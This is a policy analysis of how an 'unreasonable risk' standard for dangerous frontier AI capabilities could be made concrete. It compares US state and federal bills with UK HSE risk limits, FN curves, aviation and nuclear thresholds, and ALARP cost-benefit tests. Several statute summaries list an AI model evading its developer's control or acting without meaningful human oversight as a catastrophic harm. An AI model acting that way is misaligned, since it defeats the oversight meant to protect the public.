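# Operationalizing an "unreasonable risk" standard for dangerous AI capabilities

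## What "unreasonable risk" means and where AI law has used it

An "unreasonable risk" standard is a legal rule that makes a danger unlawful only when it is excessive in the circumstances. Cars, ladders and solvents all hurt people, but American law lets companies sell them while acting against the versions that create an unreasonable risk. Since 2024, state legislators have tried to use the same words for artificial intelligence, in bills that would have stopped a company from releasing a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Those bills did not explain how large a risk must be to count as unreasonable.

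The bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, most often 10^26 arithmetic operations. They are worried about dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause or enable severe harm, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid's control systems.

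Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, most simply by multiplying the two. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand people gives an expected loss of one life a year, the same as an accident that is certain to happen every year and kills one person. People disagree about whether the law should treat those two cases alike.

A dangerous capability is only one part of a risk. For a model's knowledge of virology to lead to deaths, someone has to want to cause them, get access to the model, get past its safeguards and carry out the laboratory work. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline. If, hypothetically, the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack were 0.5 percent without a given model and 0.6 percent with it, a regulator could call the addition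 a tenth of a percentage point or a 20 percent increase. Marginal risk also depends on which baseline is chosen. If a rival already sold an equivalent model, the developer could argue that its own model added no risk.

### Two duties in California's SB 1047

The fullest attempt to write "unreasonable risk" into AI law was California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and placed two kinds of duty on their developers.

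One was reasonable care, the negligence law standard, which requires the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Before training, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and build the ability to shut it down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. A court applying these duties would examine the developer's conduct.

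The other, in section 22603(c), prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Whether the prohibition applied depended on the risk that remained, however hard the developer had worked to reduce it.

Whether a developer took reasonable care is a separate question from whether its model poses an unreasonable risk. Suppose a company runs every test that a prudent developer would run, but the tests miss a method by which users can extract a workable route to a pathogen. The company has taken reasonable care, but its model may still pose an unreasonable risk. A careless company could also release a model that happens to be harmless. A court could make the two questions more alike by judging the risk only on what the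 developer knew at release, but the bill did not settle whether it should. The whistleblower section also separated the two, since it protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm even where the employer had broken no law.

On the harm itself SB 1047 was fairly exact. "Critical harm" meant one of four things:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
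- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in conduct that would be a serious crime if a human had committed it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

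The definition also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide that argues for the bill, says this limits the law to marginal risks and expects judges to ask whether a malicious actor could have done the same damage without the developer's help.

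The level of risk got no such treatment. The same guide presents the wording of the ban as familiar legal language and defines it as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable." This definition is circular, and it doesn't help a developer determine whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a critical harm is too high. It does indicate who would decide. Judges and juries use the "reasonable person" to apply community standards, so the bill in effect left the question to a court.

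The gap also affected the duties of care. The safety protocol had to set out a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and a catch-all clause required reasonable care to prevent such risks. A developer cannot design a test for unreasonable risk without some idea of when a risk becomes unreasonable.

Section 22606(b) lists four considerations for a court to use only in deciding whether a developer "exercised reasonable care": the quality of the developer's protocol; how faithfully the developer followed it; whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to the protocols of developers of comparably powerful models; and how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm. These considerations are relevant but not conclusive, and none of them measures how much risk remains. A developer could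 do well on all four and still not know whether it was free to release its model.

### Flexibility against notice

Supporters of the bill saw this openness as a merit. The *Section-By-Section Summary* says that developers remain free to choose how they prevent critical harm, and that the law does not dictate a particular method of cybersecurity or shutdown. It adds that tort law already makes developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, and that SB 1047 gives them more clarity than they had. The argument for flexibility is a good one, because a legislature that had fixed the tests and safeguards of 2024 in statute would have tied developers to methods that became outdated within a year or two.

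Tort law is a closer comparison for the duty of reasonable care than for the ban. Negligence cases usually begin with an injury, so the court knows what went wrong, can ask which precaution would have prevented it, and can weigh the burden of that precaution against the loss. The ban in section 22603(c) required a judgment before release, about a harm that had not happened and might never happen, and about a kind of product on which courts had no body of decisions.

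This leads to the objection about notice, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. A company deciding whether to release a model would have had to guess which risks a judge would later find unreasonable. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued for an injunction, and for a civil penalty where a violation caused death, injury or loss of property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the bill's $100 million floor, that means up to $10 million and then up to $30 million.

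Critics faulted these bills both for being too prescriptive and for being too vague. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047 when it endorsed the lighter California bill that followed. SB 1047's text gives that complaint limited support, because it required measures such as a shutdown capability, a safety protocol and a yearly outside audit but mostly left their design to the developer. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, worried that her own state's bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity."

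### From prohibition to disclosure

That bill was the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban much like California's, under which a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators that they would amend it. Her objection, set out in a memorandum issued with her signature, concerned the bill's obligations in general and did not single out the ban. The amending act, Senate Bill 8828, followed in March 2026. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it brought the New York act into line with California's newer statute, effective January 1, 2027. New York dropped the ban before it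 had bound anyone, instead of defining the limit more precisely.

The California statute that served as the template is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It grew out of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Newsom convened a working group of experts, whose final report came out in June 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

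Its central term is "catastrophic risk," which the amended New York act also uses. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that is already public in similar form does not count.

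The statute uses "foreseeable and material" to set how serious a risk must be before a developer has to write about it. Although the phrase resembles "unreasonable," the definition sets no level at which a risk becomes too great to take. Under the amended New York act, a developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators. It must comply with that framework, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because the developer chooses its own thresholds, a company that openly adopted a lax framework and kept to it would have a strong defense.

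New York went further than California on procedure. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to make rules under the act, a power its Californian counterpart lacks. The department probably could not use that power to set a risk limit, because its rules have to implement the act, which contains no such limit.

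Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The law firm Akerman notes that the act's definition of catastrophic risk opens with the same words, "foreseeable and material risk." Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes audits that confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor can find that a developer broke its promises, but the statute sets no level of risk that the auditor could use to judge whether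 those promises were too weak.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and foreign rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals gained little support, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Prohibitions on unreasonable risk were among the proposals that failed.

### Federal proposals and the return of the question

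Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute, and the federal measures in force are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invited companies to give security agencies early access to their models but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A second order followed on September 29, together with an industry accord, and the vice president stated a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. Its first deadlines came in December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and set January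 dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

The bills before Congress go beyond disclosure, and a power to stop a release raises the old problem of when to use it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, gives the most explicit answer so far. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The definition had already appeared in a June discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

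If "outweigh" means a comparison of expected values, a model passes this test when q × H is less than B, where B is the model's expected yearly benefit, H is the loss in a catastrophe and q is the yearly probability of that catastrophe. With B at $50 billion and H at $1 trillion, any probability below 5 percent a year passes. Doubling the benefit doubles the permitted probability. If a $10 million safeguard would cut the probability from 4 percent to 1 percent, it would save an expected $30 billion a year, but the test would not require it because the model already passes at 4 percent. The test also weighs benefits to customers against deaths among bystanders in a single sum, regardless of who bears the loss.

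Under the July bill, private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department, called independent verification organizations, would apply this test. Each would submit a plan with its own benchmarks, metrics and methods for the department's approval, then assess the largest developers at least every six months. To suspend or restrict a model, CFO Dive reported, the department would instead need a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. A model could therefore fail the benefit test without meeting the condition for suspension. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill as written would let the developer of a seriously threatening model decide whether to release it. The House referred the bill to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

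Imminence is also central to the draft bill that Anthropic circulated on Capitol Hill and that Politico published in October 2026. In June, Anthropic had called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous deployments, as Quartz (2026) reported. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft limits this power to risks that are foreseeable and imminent; that involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people; and that come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in the District of Columbia, who would decide.

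The numbers come from the state laws, but the word "imminent" changes their effect. A model that raised the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by one percentage point would carry an enormous expected loss, yet it would be hard to call that pandemic imminent on any particular day. Most of the criticism in October was about other features. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at the publication Transformer, said the draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and made a model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act did. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic conceded that the wording that overrides state laws was "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would rewrite it.

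Senate negotiators tried to combine the two duties in SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would impose a duty of care on companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block models it judged unsafe. No text had appeared by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

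*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading bills as of early December. The revised FRONTIER Act no longer has Obernolte as a formal sponsor and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before each release of an advanced model. Under a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models against official standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. None of the bills would displace stronger state laws. All three would let officials stop a model, so someone would have to define what counts as unacceptably dangerous.

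### What a workable test has to settle

An "unreasonable risk" standard first has to define which harms count. SB 1047 used the term "mass casualties" without giving a number, and the later laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Ten separate attacks with 40 victims each fall outside that definition, though together they harm far more people than one attack with 51 victims.

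Applying the standard also requires choosing how to measure risk. SB 1047 gave no time period, so it is unclear whether its ban concerned the chance of catastrophe in a year or over a model's whole life. Risk could be measured for each model or for all of a company's models together. The measure could be a probability or a stand-in, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge. Stand-ins are closer to what company safety frameworks use.

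Deciding whether a measured risk is unreasonable requires a standard to judge it by. A rule can set a fixed limit on the risk alone, or it can compare the risk with the burden of taking the next precaution, the benefits of the activity (as the July FRONTIER Act did), or the danger that would exist anyway. The same model can pass under one of these standards and fail under another.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Under a licensing scheme such as the MONITOR Act's, a developer cannot release a model until the government approves it, so missing evidence delays the release. Under Anthropic's draft, the release goes ahead unless the Commerce Department persuades a judge to block it, so missing evidence makes the release harder to stop.

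Someone has to decide whether a risk is unreasonable, and AI bills and laws differ on who. SB 1047 would have left the decision to a court in a suit by the Attorney General. The July FRONTIER Act gave routine assessment to licensed private firms. The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois let the companies that build the models decide how much risk is acceptable.

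## Upper limits on tolerable risk

The most direct way to define excessive risk is to set a level above which an activity must stop, whatever its benefits. Britain has the best-known system of this kind. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) then extended the approach to all the hazards HSE regulates.

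HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit, keep it under review and reduce it where they can. They accept a risk when they are willing to take it more or less as it is.

### Three regions and three kinds of reason

HSE draws its framework as a triangle with the greatest risks at the top. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and HSE rules out the activity unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually ask for more precautions. Risks in the middle region are tolerable if the operator assesses them properly, reviews them periodically, and keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing them until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

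The framework combines three criteria that regulators elsewhere have used separately. An equity criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually expressed as a maximum risk for any individual. A utility criterion compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, and a technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls in all circumstances. HSE found each inadequate alone. Equity limits can lead regulators to use worst-case estimates that exaggerate the danger. A technology criterion would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories. A utility criterion sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit can justify any risk.

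HSE's framework uses an equity criterion to set the upper limit on tolerable risk and relies mainly on a utility criterion below that limit. A technology criterion supplements both at all levels of risk. The benefit test in the July FRONTIER Act used only a utility criterion, so it had no upper limit.

### Where the individual limits came from

The limit on an individual's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. A risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable for both groups.

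HSE based these figures on risks that people already ran. In its nuclear document, HSE observed that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Fishermen faced a higher risk, as did small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers. HSE reasoned that the public's limit should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which does not make people change their behavior. HSE therefore used the risks of British life in the 1980s to set limits on what people should have to tolerate.

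Upper limits on tolerable risk rarely constrain anyone in practice. Construction workers had a 1 in 21,438 chance of dying at work in 1999/2000, far below the limit. Public concern about a hazard often matters more than the level of risk. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, which is in the broadly acceptable region, but HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks on their tenants' heating.

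Limits on individual risk also ignore how many people share the danger. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two events that carry the same individual risk, although one harms a single person and the other kills more than a hundred. This gap is manageable for a chemical plant, since only a few thousand people live close enough to be in danger, but an AI model could endanger people anywhere. If all eight billion people in the world faced a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year, and even at the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million it would be 8,000.

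### The 50-death limit

HSE therefore has a separate criterion for societal risk, the risk of many deaths at once. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 (0.02 percent) a year.

That figure comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to homes. HSE studied the chance of a major accident there, and the study led to safety improvements. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

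The size of the accident has fallen over time at the same frequency. HSE's 1992 revision described the risk at Canvey after improvements as a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties. An appendix to the same document, summarizing a study of the transport of dangerous substances, gives 500 deaths at that frequency. By 2001 the number was 50. The passage of *Reducing risks, protecting people* that traces the limit to Canvey does not mention this change, which made the limit considerably stricter.

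HSE intended the limit for a "single major industrial activity," such as all the chemical units that one company controls on one site, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. It had in mind cases where there is some choice about accepting the hazard, such as a proposal to keep a chemical works operating beside a housing estate. It warned that the criterion might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so applying it to AI goes far beyond its intended use.

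Regulators have also allowed some risks labelled "intolerable" to continue. *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), an HSE paper, reports estimates that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the limit. HSE's since-withdrawn instructions for inspectors, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, stated that the agency did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk. Operators were to take low-cost measures voluntarily and make larger improvements when old plant was due for replacement.

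### Extending the limit to larger disasters

A limit for 50 deaths does not specify how rare an accident that kills 5,000 should be, so risk analysts use an FN curve, which shows the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a site is expected to have an accident that kills ten people once in 2,000 years and one that kills a hundred once in 20,000 years. Its curve would show a frequency of about 1 in 1,800 per year for ten or more deaths and 1 in 20,000 per year for a hundred or more. A regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the site passes if its whole curve lies below the line.

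Both axes use logarithmic scales, so a straight limit line through HSE's point has the formula:

F = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a

The exponent a sets the steepness of the line. At a slope of minus one (a = 1), an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and at minus two (a = 2), a hundred times rarer.

| Deaths in one event | Highest yearly frequency, slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope −2 |
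|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 5 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 trillion |

At 5,000 deaths the two lines differ by a factor of 100, and at 5 million by a factor of 100,000. Accident data cannot show which line is right, because the choice of slope is a value judgment about whether one disaster that kills 5,000 people is worse than a hundred accidents that kill 50 each. A slope of minus one gives no extra weight to the single disaster. *Societal risk criteria*, by the consultancy TÜV, explains that a steeper line builds in aversion to accidents with many deaths.

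HSE's inspectors and the transport study both used a slope of minus one. O'Donnell cites a literature review that gives this choice some support, having found little sign that people object to large death tolls as such. People react more strongly to accidents that they dread, can blame on a company or government, or see as a sign of further danger. An AI-enabled biological attack would probably meet all three conditions, and a regulator could take that into account without changing the slope.

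A better argument for a steeper line at very high death tolls is that a count of deaths leaves out more and more of the harm. A pandemic that kills 5 million people also overwhelms hospitals and disrupts food supplies, which kills others and leaves survivors worse off. HSE made a similar point about a nuclear accident approaching the size of Chernobyl, which would leave land and buildings unusable. If deaths are a stand-in for total damage, and damage grows faster than deaths, the limit should fall faster as deaths increase.

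### From words to numbers in aviation and American nuclear power

American aviation rules require catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable." The Federal Aviation Administration quantified that term in 1988. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the agency's limit is a probability of one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

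Regulators derived this number from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in every million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in 10 million per flight hour for all system failures together. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion per flight hour for each.

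*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which recommends similar limits for AI, converts aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours to one per 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. That limit applies to each kind of failure. The original limit for all of a plane's system failures combined is one catastrophe in about 1,140 years of flight. An AI regulator that applied the one in a billion limit to a whole model would therefore be a hundred times stricter than aviation, at least per hour of operation. Limits set per use also allow more catastrophes as use grows. If a model held a billion conversations a day and each had a one in a billion chance of leading to catastrophe, the expected rate would be one catastrophe a day.

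The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated in its 1986 policy statement on safety goals that people should bear no significant additional risk to life and health from living near a reactor. It interpreted "significant" as more than 0.1 percent of the risk they already faced. For someone close to a plant, the chance of a prompt death in a reactor accident should be below 0.1 percent of the chance of dying in all other accidents, and the chance of a fatal cancer caused by the plant below 0.1 percent of the chance of one from other causes. At American death rates of the time, the limits were about 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for fatal cancer.

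In all three systems, officials started from a recorded level of deaths that people already lived with, and set the limit at that level or a fraction of it. They used judgment to choose the fraction, but anyone could see the baseline. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. A regulator could borrow a baseline from pandemics, terrorism or industrial accidents, but each would give a different limit.

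These numbers are still open to political revision. Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce concluded in 2025 that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk, NEI Magazine reported. By the end of September 2026, the government was more than 90 days late in clarifying its risk definitions, according to a think-tank assessment described in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026).

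Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, describes a US proposal to end the duty to reduce radiation doses below the legal limits where possible. Critics of that duty say it forced companies into ever stricter measures and left "reasonable" ambiguous. Without the duty, however, companies would be permitted to let doses rise to the limits. Bowles (2003), in *ALARP Evaluation*, a paper on dam safety, warns that risks below a limit are not necessarily acceptable, even though risks above it are unacceptable.

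### Attaching a frequency to the AI laws

The AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois also use the number 50, but only to define a catastrophe, without specifying a frequency. A legislature could add one by borrowing from HSE and prohibiting developers from releasing a model if the yearly chance that it will materially contribute to 50 or more deaths in one incident is above 1 in 5,000.

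That rule would be much stricter than anything Congress has considered. The hypothetical model that raised the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack from 0.5 to 0.6 percent would add five times the risk the limit allows. In the worked example, the FRONTIER Act's benefit test allowed risks just under 5 percent a year, about 250 times the limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives, as an example of a limit, a 10 percent yearly chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the damage killed 50 people, that chance would be 500 times what HSE regards as intolerable. The rule would be even stricter if it counted serious injuries as well as deaths, as the statutes do.

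HSE's reasoning suggests that a limit of 1 in 5,000 might be too high for AI. HSE wrote in its nuclear document that society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it has some choice about whether to accept the hazard, and it set a benchmark for new nuclear stations ten times stricter than its general limit for members of the public. A regulator can refuse an unreleased model before anyone depends on it, whereas closing Canvey would have meant shutting down working plants.

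Companies have mostly avoided stating such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts the nuclear industry's numbers with the capability thresholds that AI developers use instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer's framework for not explicitly mentioning a risk tolerance, and recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a company that sees its risk estimate before choosing a limit has a strong incentive to decide that the estimate is acceptable, which is a good reason to set the limit early. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set it, but because risk estimates are so unreliable, they would for now use the limit only to inform decisions.

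Even with good estimates, the British limit would be hard to apply to AI because HSE's limit covers one site, while a model is used in many places at once, alongside its competitors. If ten developers each pose a risk of exactly 1 in 5,000 a year, together they would cause an average of one catastrophe every 500 years, and the chance of at least one over a decade would be about 2 percent. The 2 percent figure assumes that the risks are independent. If they all depend on the same fact, such as whether current models can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a catastrophe in any given year is less likely, but several could happen together.

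HSE faced the same difficulty with reactors. The 1988 edition of its nuclear document proposed a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole program of reactors, because any of the plants could be the source. In 1992 HSE settled for a limit on each plant, because nobody knew how many reactors there would be or how safe future designs would be, and competing utilities would propose them one at a time. The transport study also attempted a national estimate, multiplying Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous substances by the tonnage handled in all of Britain, but could not determine whether the result marked an intolerable level of national risk.

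An AI regulator could divide a national limit among developers, giving each a limit of 1 in 50,000 if there were ten. It would have to decide whether an eleventh company may enter and, if so, whose share to reduce. Each developer would have to divide its own share further. Stanley and colleagues stress that tolerability limits cover all hazards together, so a single accident scenario needs a stricter target. If a model's risk from biological weapons alone reached its limit, any additional risk from cyberattacks would exceed it.

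Limits on individual producers can also move a danger without reducing it. In 1974, an explosion killed 28 people at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. The owners rebuilt the plant with a safer process that used phenol, but another site had to make the phenol by a method at least as hazardous as the original process (Kletz, *Looking Beyond ALARP*, 2004). Similarly, an AI developer that withholds a model to stay within its limit might lose its users to a rival with weaker safeguards.

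A second problem is that the limit is a frequency, and a release is a single event. Engineers can estimate how often a storage tank fails because they have decades of failure records from many tanks. When assessors put the risk from a new model at 1 in 5,000, they are mostly expressing uncertainty about facts that are already fixed. Suppose they estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the model can provide decisive help with a weapon and, if it can, a 1 in 50 chance each year that someone uses it to kill 50 people. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 5,000 a year, which is the limit. But if the model has the ability, the true risk is 2 percent a year for as long as people have access to it, which could be indefinitely if anyone can download its weights.

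Human extinction lies beyond the range of the curve. Extending the line to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year at a slope of minus one, and about 1 in 100 billion billion at minus two. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) examined fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. He concluded that consistency with radiation policy required a risk no higher than about 1 in a million billion a year, even on very risk-tolerant assumptions and with no value placed on future generations. Counting those generations would justify a far lower limit.

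Nobody could show that an AI model met any of these limits, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than the risk it was supposed to rule out. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, which concerns the same collider fears, calls even a one-in-a-million probability of error "alarmingly high" when the possible outcome is a global catastrophe. In 2001, HSE wrote that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely they are, because their consequences are too extreme, but it did not attach a number to these risks.

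## The gross disproportion test

An upper limit rules out the worst risks, but it doesn't determine how much more an operator below the limit should do. Britain uses a test from a coal-mining case to decide that. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. According to a case summary by the advice charity CASCAIDr (2017), an owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the failure was not "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained what those words meant.

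Under Lord Justice Asquith's test, the owner weighs the amount of risk against the sacrifice that would avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble." The owner has a defense only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner must therefore take a precaution even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk. The owner also has to prove the disproportion, and so loses if the two are roughly equal or if nobody compared them.

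The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the qualified duty to employers in general. HSE treats the legal phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" and ALARP as the same test. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes the task as adopting precautions unless the sacrifice rules them out. The test therefore starts with a presumption in favor of each precaution rather than an even balance.

### How the calculation works

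The work begins with a list of precautions. A 2006 presentation by the British pipeline operators' association, UKOPA (2006), boils the exercise down to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" For each further precaution, the operator estimates how many deaths and injuries it would prevent, converts them into money, and compares the result with the cost. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, gives the rule as a formula. An operator may refuse a measure only if

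C / B > DF

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the money value of the harm it prevents, and DF is the disproportion factor, the multiple by which cost may exceed benefit before the operator can say no. For a single kind of accident that kills N people, B is N × V × Δp, where Δp is the cut in the accident's probability and V is the value of preventing a fatality.

That value is the sum official analysts assign to reducing risk by one expected death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, and explained that this corresponds to an average person paying about £10 to cut a risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people each paid £10 for that reduction, they would spend £1 million in total and expect one fewer death. HSE took the figure from road safety and doubled it for deaths from cancer, because it believed people would pay more to avoid them. In a written answer to Parliament in July 2002,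 recorded in Hansard, a transport minister gave the official value as £1.14 million in 2000 prices. The UK government now publishes the value in its *TAG data book*, a set of standard values for appraising transport projects.

The checklist works through the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Analysts estimate the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The expected number of deaths over that time is 0.005. The checklist values preventing each death at £1.25 million, so preventing these is worth £6,250. The injuries add £1,950. Eliminating the risk is therefore worth £8,200, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the company might have to spend up to about £82,000 to do it.

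That is a small sum for an accident that would kill 20 people. Many engineering changes cost more, so on the arithmetic alone the company could decline to make them. To prevent this, HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument that risks are ALARP. The checklist adds that an operator cannot use one to justify an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering, or to avoid established good practice unless the operator's alternative is at least as effective.

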